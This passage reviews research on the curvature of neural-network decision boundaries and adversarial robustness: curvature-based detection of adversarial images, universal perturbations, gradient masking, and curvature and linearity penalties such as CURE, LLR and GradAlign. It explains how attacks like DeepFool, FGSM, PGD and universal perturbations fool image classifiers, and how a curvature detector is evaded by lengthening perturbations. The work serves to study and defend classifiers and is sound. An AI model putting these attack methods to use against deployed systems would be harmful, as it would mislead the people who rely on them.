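Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point closest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. They used two early convolutional networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network. Most principal curvatures were approximately zero. A few were large, some positive and some negative, and the profile was skewed towards negative values.

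Near-flatness explains why the √(n/m) rule worked well in the tests on random subspaces described earlier. A random direction is a mixture of thousands of principal directions, so a few strongly curved ones hardly affect the curvature along it. In those tests, the measured distances grew by up to 10% more than the rule predicted, which a slight negative average curvature would produce.

The strongly curved directions were partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the directions in which the boundary curved most near 100 training images, then extracted the main directions these had in common. Near 1,000 unseen images, the boundary also curved far more along these shared directions than along random ones. The top few shared directions looked like small striped patches.

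The network was also much more sensitive to noise within the first 200 shared directions than to noise at right angles to them. Adversarial perturbations made with DeepFool had 64% of their length in this 200-dimensional subspace for LeNet and 60% for Network-in-Network. Random noise had 25% of its length there, as expected for 200 of 3,072 dimensions. The difference between two randomly chosen images had about 10%, or 1% of its squared length. Real images therefore differ very little along the directions in which the boundary bends most.

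### Telling clean images from perturbed ones

Fawzi and colleagues used the tendency towards negative curvature to detect adversarial examples. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so the part of the boundary nearest the perturbed image is the part it has just crossed. The mean curvature changes sign because the boundary is now viewed from the other side, where a surface that bent away from the original image bends towards the perturbed one. The sign alone correctly identified 97% of clean images and 96% of perturbed images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for Network-in-Network.

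The change of sign follows from geometry, while the finding that clean images are nearly always on the same side of the bend is empirical. This may be partly because measuring at the nearest boundary point excludes strong positive curvature but not strong negative curvature. Nobody has measured how much of the asymmetry comes from this selection.

For larger ImageNet networks, the researchers estimated the mean curvature from random directions at the image, without searching for the boundary. With the best threshold, they detected perturbed images on GoogLeNet with more than 95% accuracy. They also used the method to guess a perturbed image's original class, by choosing the rival class whose boundary curved around the image most. The guess was right for 92% of images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

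Detection became less accurate when the researchers made the perturbations two or five times longer. This is a serious weakness in a defence, because an attacker can easily lengthen a perturbation while keeping it invisible. A longer perturbation moves the image deeper into the wrong class region, where the piece of boundary it crossed may no longer be the closest or resemble its surroundings.

The paper gives clean images a negative mean curvature in its text but a positive one in the labels of its results table. It also defines F as the image's own class minus the rival, then reverses the order in the detection algorithm. Under the sign convention used here, the algorithm as written classifies images with negative mean curvature as clean, so the text is probably right and the table labels are probably swapped.

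### Why one perturbation can fool a network on most images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer for most images when added to them. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is fitted to one image and generally does not do this. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) explains universal perturbations by directions in which the decision boundary is curved near many different images.

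They first show that if the boundary is flat and the shortest changes that move images across it all lie in a common m-dimensional subspace, then a step along some direction in that subspace, either forwards or backwards, will move most images across. The required step length grows as √m. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is at most 9. For deep networks, the shortest changes spread over many more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat model predicts larger universal perturbations than those found.

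In the table above, a sideways step of 1.73 crossed the boundary without any movement along the gradient. If the boundary is positively curved around many images along the same sideways direction, one step in that direction fools the network on all of them, even if their gradients have no common direction.

The theorem makes this precise. Take the boundary distance of every image as 1. Suppose there is an m-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every image, all but a share β of directions have boundary cross-sections with curvature of at least a level set by κ. Then some vector of length at most

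(1/κ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

changes the answer for all but a share δ + β of the images. The second term is the length of the sideways step. The first allows for vectors that happen to lean away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in a large subspace is nearly at right angles to any given gradient.

The theorem's κ is half the curvature defined earlier, because its equation for the boundary omits a factor of one half. A curvature of 0.2 therefore means κ = 0.1, and with m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a length of about 5.6 times the boundary distance. Random noise in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 would need a length of about 55 times the boundary distance.

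To test the explanation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the projected Hessians near 100 CIFAR-10 training images for LeNet and kept the most positively curved directions. The boundary was also positively curved along most of these directions near 1,000 unseen images. The researchers then drew random vectors from the subspace these directions span and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools the network on most images. Vectors from the best choices of subspace changed the network's answer for nearly 85% of unseen images. An earlier search algorithm did about equally well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from a subspace built from the shortest changes that fool the network, without using curvature, changed fewer answers.

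This is strong evidence for the explanation, because curvature predicted in advance which random vectors would work. The earlier algorithm also supports it, because its perturbations pointed along directions of high positive curvature even though the algorithm does not explicitly use curvature. The subspace contains many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, which explains why retraining a network on a few of them leaves others available. It also overlaps with the corresponding subspace of a second network, which explains why universal perturbations can transfer between networks.

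The boundary can have negative mean curvature and still allow universal perturbations, because the mean covers thousands of directions and universal perturbations need only a few that are positively curved near most images. This curvature argument doesn't apply to the shortest perturbation of a single image, which goes straight to the boundary and needs no curvature.

### Accuracy depends on the same directions

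Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recommend stopping the network from using the curved directions. Experiments by Jetley and colleagues suggest that this would reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because the network also needs those directions to classify them.

For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to its boundary and averaged the Hessians of the score difference there. They then ranked the eigenvectors of this average by curvature. Moving images further along a strongly positively curved direction, with either sign, pushed more of them into the class. For instance, adding a mild diamond pattern to an image of a deer caused it to be classified as a frog. Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range of magnitudes.

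The main experiment kept only each image's components along a chosen set of directions. When these were the most curved directions for each class, a fairly small number often recovered most of the network's accuracy, and it made little difference whether the curvature was positive or negative. The same number of flat directions recovered far less. Perturbations from three attacks, including a universal one, were concentrated in the same subspaces that supported accuracy.

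To check that this was not just a coincidence of existing attacks, the researchers ran DeepFool within each subspace separately. It found short perturbations only in subspaces that also contained information the network used for classification. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues likewise found that the boundary is closest along discriminative directions.

The result is also consistent with the curved directions accounting for little of the difference between images, because a direction can account for a tiny share of the pixel variation and still carry much of the information that separates the classes. The network's reliance on the curved directions is not overfitting in the usual sense, since accuracy on training and test images was nearly the same when only the most curved directions were kept, and a gap opened as flatter ones were added.

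Jetley and colleagues then tested a simple defence on the ImageNet network AlexNet. They shrank each image from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy on 2,000 images fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and the success rate of DeepFool's original perturbations fell from 100% to 41.65%. Making the perturbations ten times longer raised their success rate to 88.30%, although they were still less than 2% as long as the images. An attack designed for the shrunken images could succeed more often.

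These experiments show that removing the vulnerable directions from an existing network lowers its accuracy, but not that a network trained differently would need the same directions. The measure of curvature is also imprecise because it omits the projection onto the tangent space, so the scores may bend in some of the "curved" directions while the boundary itself does not.

High curvature may be just one sign that the network is sensitive to a direction, rather than the essential property. When the researchers ranked directions by how strongly they appeared in a collection of DeepFool perturbations, which mainly reflect gradients, they saw the same pattern of accuracy. They suggest that a direction with high curvature near an image usually also has steep slopes over a wider range. The evidence that curvature plays a separate role is stronger for universal perturbations, where the subspace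 of shortest changes worked less well.

### Random, standard and adversarially trained networks

Deep networks do not automatically have nearly flat decision boundaries. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied untrained networks with smooth units and random weights large enough for small differences between inputs to grow from layer to layer. A linear classifier at the last layer has a flat boundary there, but the same boundary is curved in the input space. Its most strongly positive and negative principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers. Depth therefore allows very strong bending, but the result does not predict the curvature of a trained classifier's boundary, because these networks were untrained and the boundary points were not near real images.

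Paiton and colleagues provide the most recent measurements on trained networks. They measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, in ResNet-50 networks with standard and adversarial training. They found these points with their search for orthogonal adversarial directions. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the network with standard training, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, which agrees with the text of the 2017 study.

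They also found that curvature was much larger within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random ones. This confirms on a newer network that strong bending is concentrated in the directions where the network is vulnerable, and that a random sample of directions would mostly miss this bending.

In the network with standard training, the mean curvature within the adversarial subspaces was also mostly negative. This need not contradict the account of universal perturbations, which depends on positive curvature, because the two studies chose their directions differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for positive curvature shared by many images, while Paiton and colleagues looked for the closest boundary points around each image separately. The comparison suggests that a boundary can be close to an image in many directions without curving around it.

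Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. The effect was greater near the images than at boundary points between two test images, and greater in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. A smaller check on WideResNet-70, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave largely similar results. Curvature was generally lower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, except within the adversarial subspaces of the adversarially trained network, where it was higher. These results link flatness with robustness but do not show that one causes the other, since adversarial training also moves the boundary further from the images. Researchers have tested whether flatness causes robustness by penalising curvature directly during training.

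### The dispute over earlier formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used incorrect formulas for curvature and gave no derivations. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where the correct value is 0.1, the average error was about 150,000 for a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, 0.01 for the formula from Poole and colleagues, and almost zero for the formula from Paiton and colleagues.

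The large error comes from the thesis's projection formula, I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which does not divide by the squared length of the gradient. The formula removes the gradient component only if the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same formula, although their code may have used a gradient of length 1. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have computed correct values in practice.

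The 2026 paper's objection to the formula from Poole and colleagues is much weaker. That formula does use a gradient of length 1, and its error in all nine sphere tests is exactly the correct curvature divided by the number of dimensions. A projected n × n matrix has n eigenvalues: the n − 1 principal curvatures and an extra zero for the gradient direction. Counting the zero as a curvature produces exactly this error, and leaving it out removes the error. The 2026 paper's own derivation uses the projected Hessian divided by the gradient length as an intermediate step. For CIFAR-10, including the extra zero would change the mean curvature by about one part in 3,000.

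In their work on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their subspace without dividing the projected Hessian by the gradient length. This omission does not change the signs or the ranking of directions at any one boundary point. But doubling all of a network's scores would double the measured values without moving the boundary, so their sizes cannot be compared between networks.

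## Does flattening a network make it robust?

The direct way to test whether flatness causes robustness is to train a network with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples, then attack it. If curvature is a main cause of vulnerability, the penalty should raise robust accuracy.

Most researchers who have tried to flatten a network penalise the curvature of the loss rather than the curvature of the decision boundary, because they can compute loss curvature at the image itself without first searching for a boundary point. The two kinds of curvature are related but not the same, which affects how to interpret the results.

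### How loss curvature limits the distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived a bound for a classifier with two classes. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at a correctly classified image x, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The classes tie at a probability of one half, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A change r therefore succeeds if it raises the loss by c = log 2 − ℓ(x). Suppose that the loss near x is quadratic:

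ℓ(x + r) = ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and H is its Hessian. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, and suppose it is positive. A change of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α through the gradient and at most ½να² through the curvature. To succeed, it needs

‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c

Solving for α gives a lower limit on the length of any successful change:

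α ≥ (‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

A step along u, the direction in which the loss curves most, gives an upper limit. The length at which it succeeds comes from the same formula, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The two limits coincide if the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 expected for two random directions.

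The table shows the lower limit for c = 1.

| Curvature ν | Gradient length 1 | Gradient length 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Reducing the curvature from 40 to 0 multiplies the limit by five if the gradient is small, but only by about 1.5 if it is large. At zero curvature, the distance is c/‖g‖, and only a smaller gradient or a more confident prediction can increase it.

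The quadratic assumption fails even for a linear classifier. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 and the gradient of that lead has a constant length of 10. The boundary is then flat and 0.4 away from the image. The loss, log(1 + e^−lead), has a gradient of length 0.18 and a curvature of 1.77 at the image. From these values, the formula gives a distance of 0.78, nearly twice the true value, because the loss rises faster towards the boundary than a quadratic fitted at the image.

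All of the curvature in this example comes from converting scores into a loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, the curvature is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the score gradient. A penalty on loss curvature can therefore work by making the scores less steep, without flattening the boundary. The same problem affects several of the experiments below.

### CURE, a direct penalty on curvature

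Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first measured how training on adversarial examples changes the loss. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 on adversarial images made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Starting from a trained network separated the effect of the adversarial images from the other effects of a full training run. They then estimated the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 test images by comparing gradients at nearby points. A few eigenvalues were large in the original network, and fine-tuning greatly reduced them.

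Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack that changes every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. If the loss is nearly linear, the gradient is nearly the same across the whole permitted range, so further steps add little.

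The researchers then designed a penalty, CURE, to reduce curvature directly. Ideally it would shrink all the eigenvalues of H, and the sum of their squares equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. That average is expensive to estimate, and most directions are nearly flat anyway. CURE uses a single direction that tends to be strongly curved, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. The penalty is

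‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

For each image, CURE computes the gradient, takes a short step h along z, computes the gradient again, and adds the squared difference between the two gradients to the training loss. This takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack. The classification loss still uses only unperturbed images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks with this penalty for 20 epochs, then attacked them on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

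| Network and measure | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved 83% of adversarial training's gain on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN, with ε = 12/255, robust accuracy was 0.9% with standard training, 28.4% with CURE and 33% with adversarial training. The researchers suggest that CURE falls short because their quadratic analysis misses higher-order effects, or because the settings were imperfect.

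They conclude that adversarial training works mainly by lowering curvature, and that the lower curvature is not just a by-product. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the penalty depends on the size of the gradients as well as on how much their direction changes. Halving the gradient everywhere would cut the penalty to a quarter even if the loss surface kept the same shape.

### Gradient masking

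Some of CURE's robust accuracy could be due to gradient masking, which happens when the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss further away. Masking makes attacks fail without moving the boundary much.

For example, suppose the lead of the correct class at distance s along some direction is 1 − s + 0.1 sin(50s). The sine term changes the lead by at most 0.1, so the boundary is still roughly 1 away. But the slope of the lead at the image is −1 + 5 = 4, so the lead appears to grow in this direction. An attack that follows the gradient in small steps moves backwards and gets stuck at the nearest local minimum, about 0.03 from the image. Masking can also occur if the gradient is almost zero at the image but grows quickly nearby.

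One way to detect gradient masking is to give the attack more steps. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the CURE-trained WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Another is to use an attack that needs no gradients, such as SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs at nearby points. Masked gradients would have given SPSA an advantage over PGD, but it was the weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

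Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later tested CURE with a stronger attack that targets every incorrect class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starting points. The published CURE network kept 37.6% accuracy, and a version trained by Qin and colleagues kept 45.4%. Most of CURE's robustness therefore seems real, though this test doesn't identify its cause.

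Adversarial training can produce masking if the attack used in training is too weak. Qin and colleagues trained the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and tested each version with the strong attack.

| PGD steps during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

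With one or two steps, the loss around the images became extremely jagged. With four or more, it was close to linear.

### Local linearization

Qin and colleagues measured this jaggedness as the largest error of the linear approximation within the permitted range:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ no larger than ε

It was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. From the definition, every permitted change satisfies

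|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

This bound doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic, but it again has two terms, one for the slope and one for the departure from linearity. Both must be small to guarantee that the loss stays low.

The training method, local linearity regularization (LLR), penalises both. At each training step, it searches for the change δ* at which the linear approximation is most wrong, then minimises

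ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

where λ and μ are fixed weights. LLR never trains the network to classify a perturbed image, but it does search the neighbourhood of each image much as an attack would. It is therefore a less clean test of flatness than CURE.

Qin and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using the same WideResNet architecture for each. One of them, TRADES, is related to adversarial training and explicitly balances accuracy against robustness.

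| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a weak attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training looked best under the weak attack, but LLR was ahead under the strongest. LLR's lead is small, though. A deeper network trained with LLR reached 52.8%, compared with 52.6% for the published TRADES network.

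The gains on ImageNet were larger. With ε = 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and was also more accurate on clean images. LLR needed two search steps per update where adversarial training used 30, which cut training time on 128 specialised processors from 36 hours to 7. The accuracy results come from 1,000 test images and a weaker attack than the one used on CIFAR-10, because targeting all thousand classes would have taken days.

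With a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255 on ImageNet, no method kept more than 8% accuracy under attack, and LLR's clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues argue that this limit lets the attacker change the image too much. In one of their examples, the attack visibly erased the kerb beside a bobsled.

They also tried LLR without the slope term. Robust accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. This looks like good evidence that linearity is nearly enough. But Qin and colleagues also prove that, for the standard classification loss, a penalty on γ limits the slope as well:

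|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √( (2/p) (γ(ε, x) + e) )

Here p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. As in the linear example above, steep scores make the loss curve, so removing the explicit slope term still leaves an indirect slope penalty. The experiment therefore can't separate the two effects.

### Why single-step adversarial training collapses

Adversarial training with FGSM needs only one gradient per attack. Training often goes well at first, but then robustness disappears within a single epoch, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

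FGSM finds the most damaging change if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked how close the gradient is to constant using gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and near 0 when they are almost unrelated.

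In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Afterwards, FGSM no longer found damaging changes, so training on its images gave no protection against them.

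An earlier proposal started FGSM from a random point, on the theory that this made the training images more varied. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable ε only from 6/255 to 9/255. To test the theory, Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every perturbation in PGD training to change each pixel value by exactly ε up or down, which removed the extra variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, about the same as the 50.5% from ordinary PGD training.

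They propose instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Their results support this explanation: plain FGSM reached 45.4% robust accuracy without any randomness when the step was reduced from 8/255 to 7/255, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with the full 8/255 step. They stopped training before the collapse in all three cases.

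Collapse can happen in shallow networks too. In a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, one filter became an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment. Unlike the penalties in CURE and LLR, it depends only on the directions of the gradients, so shrinking the gradients doesn't reduce it. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255 and in 200-epoch training runs. It required about three times as much computation as plain FGSM training. On ImageNet, FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary there.

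This is the clearest evidence that linearity has an effect of its own, but the effect is on training. GradAlign keeps a one-step attack accurate enough to train against, and the robustness still comes from training on the adversarial images. Later work also used linearity to support adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the error of the linear approximation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the images also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity.

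Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images gradually declines as training continues. GradAlign didn't prevent this, but *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that low-curvature activation functions largely prevent it.

### Low curvature without a small gradient

Testing whether low curvature is enough to make a network robust requires reducing curvature without changing the gradient. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues came closest to doing this in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022). They measured normalised curvature, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss Hessian divided by the length of the loss gradient. Doubling the loss everywhere leaves this ratio unchanged.

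Srinivas and colleagues proved that a network's normalised curvature is at most a weighted sum of its layers' curvatures, with weights that depend on the layers' slopes. Linear layers have no curvature, so all of it comes from the activation functions. The researchers replaced ReLU with a version of softplus, a smooth function with an adjustable sharpness β. At high β it bends as sharply as ReLU, and at low β it is nearly a straight line. Training adjusts β in every layer, with a penalty on high values that is computed without images or attacks. The design also limits the slopes of the linear layers.

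The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over two runs. The gradient and curvature are averages over test images, and the last two columns show accuracy under PGD with changes of L2 length 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
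| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature network had about a quarter of the standard network's curvature but a slightly larger gradient, and its accuracy against perturbations of size 0.1 was only 2 percentage points higher. Softplus with weight decay reduced curvature just as much but barely improved accuracy. A penalty on the gradient raised accuracy by more than 23 points. It also reduced curvature, but by less than the low-curvature design, so lower curvature can't account for most of that gain.

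The CURE network and the gradient-penalty network had gradients of the same length and nearly the same accuracy. The CURE network had much higher curvature than the low-curvature network, yet it was about 22 points more accurate at 0.1. The simplest explanation is that CURE's robustness comes mostly from smaller gradients, contrary to its designers' conclusion.

Curvature still has some effect once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at length 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. One would expect the effect to grow with length, since the curvature term in the bound grows with the square of the length and the gradient term grows only linearly.

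Srinivas and colleagues describe low curvature as necessary for robustness, but their theorem doesn't prove this. It states that, for a change δ and normalised curvature C, the loss changes by at most about

‖δ‖ ‖∇ℓ‖ (1 + ½‖δ‖C)

An upper limit of this kind shows that a small gradient and low curvature are together enough to make a network robust, but not that a network with high curvature must be vulnerable. It is also a poor predictor here. With the average values in the table and a change of length 0.1, the limit is about 29 for the standard network and 10 for the low-curvature one, yet their accuracies differ by only 2 points.

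The comparison is limited because the perturbations are short, the results come from one architecture on one dataset, and normalised curvature still describes the loss rather than the boundary. But the main result agrees with the flat-boundary formula, in which distance is the lead divided by the gradient length. A flat function can still have a steep gradient, which shortens that distance. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the boundary was perfectly flat but only 0.1 from every image.

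Methods that aim for guarantees limit both curvature and slope. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trains networks with a penalty on an upper bound for their curvature, to certify a radius around each image within which no change alters the network's prediction. One version of the method also limits every layer to a slope of at most 1.

### Newer geometric penalties and the standard defence

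Two studies from 2026 use other geometric penalties, and neither isolates the effect of flatness. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks one layer at a time, with a penalty that controls the ratio of between-class to within-class distances among images, measured in each layer's outputs. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks resisted FGSM and random noise better than one trained in the usual way. Resistance to FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, since the collapsed network described above had 86.7% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

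*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) studies classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points sampled from the surface of a three-dimensional object. Its method penalises a network for changing its prediction under small rotations and random shifts of the points that barely alter the surface's local shape. It also gives the network extra inputs that describe that shape. Accuracy, averaged over several attacks, rose by 20.0 percentage points on the ModelNet40 dataset and 8.8 on ScanObjectNN, without adversarial training.

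These gains could come from the extra inputs, from training on randomly shifted points, or from the penalty itself. The study's "manifold" is also the surface of a single three-dimensional object, not the surface formed by all realistic point clouds in the much larger input space. The results therefore have little direct bearing on whether flattening a network's function around the data manifold makes the network robust.

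Adversarial training remains the standard defence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a 2020 re-evaluation of recent defences in which only methods that used additional unlabelled data beat standard PGD training. In 2026, Paiton and colleagues wrote that adversarial training was still widely considered the state of the art.

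## How much of the input space does each class region fill?

The measurements so far describe the decision boundary close to real images. Another explanation of adversarial examples is based on the whole class region, which is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat". If this region extends far in nearly every direction of the input space, it passes close to every possible image, including photographs of dogs and trucks, and a small change is enough to move one of these images into the region.

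If a wire and a metal sheet are stretched across a room, a random point in the room is usually much closer to the sheet. The distance from a point to a flat d-dimensional surface in n dimensions has n − d components, one for each direction perpendicular to the surface, so it tends to shrink as d grows.

Strictly speaking, every confident class region of every CIFAR-10 network has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, however robust the network is. This is because a network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels. If it is 95% sure that an image shows a cat, it stays more than 90% sure after a small enough change in any direction. Researchers who compare networks therefore use an effective dimension, which roughly counts the directions in which the region extends far.

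### Random slices through the input space

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated this effective dimension with random slices. Two flat surfaces in n dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least n. In three dimensions, for example, a line generally meets a plane but misses another line. So if a random slice needs m dimensions to reliably hit a class region, the region's effective dimension is n − m.

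The researchers drew a random m-dimensional slice through a training image from outside the target class, then followed the gradient within the slice to find the input with the highest probability of the target class. They repeated this ten times for each m and recorded the m at which the probability reached 50%. For a ResNet that classified over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, fewer than 72 random directions were enough for every class, which puts the effective dimension of each class region above 3,000.

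For regions that are not flat, the theory uses a quantity called Gaussian width. Project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, and call the result S. The width is

w(S) = E[ max g·s over all s in S ]

where g is a random vector of n independent standard normal numbers. The effective dimension is w(S)².

Because the projection discards distance, a region counts as large if it covers a wide range of directions from the starting image, however far away it is. With a two-class linear classifier, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, almost any line through the image eventually crosses the flat boundary, so a one-dimensional slice is enough to reach the other class. The effective dimension is then 3,071 whether the boundary is 0.1 or 10 away, so a value above 3,000 doesn't by itself imply a nearby boundary.

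In 2022, Fort and colleagues found that the effective dimension of class regions rose as they increased the training set from 250 to 50,000 images, and was higher in wider networks. It was lower in networks trained on shuffled labels and in ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Among WideResNets of 11 widths, those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to ordinary corruptions such as blur. They concluded that more robust networks tend to have higher-dimensional class regions. Two of the researchers later reported the opposite for adversarial robustness.

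### Samples that start from noise

In their 2026 paper, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli sampled the class regions directly. They started each sample from an image of uniform random noise. They then changed the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, clipped them to the range from 0 to 1, and repeated these steps until the network was more than 90% confident. They collected up to a million samples per class and used two methods to estimate dimension.

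The first is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal components, it is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, but one variance of 90 and ten of 1 give a ratio of only 1.2, because directions with relatively small variance add little to the ratio.

The second estimate uses a version of Pope and colleagues' neighbour-distance method, with only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of points for which r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ^(−d). The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high values as lower bounds.

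| Network | Participation ratio, class region | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, class region | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072 values) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
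| CLIP, full-size images (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The researchers defined CLIP's region for a prompt as all images whose similarity to the prompt is at least 0.6, about twice the score of a typical real photograph. The region for a prompt of random letters had the same dimension as the region for a prompt about bedrooms.

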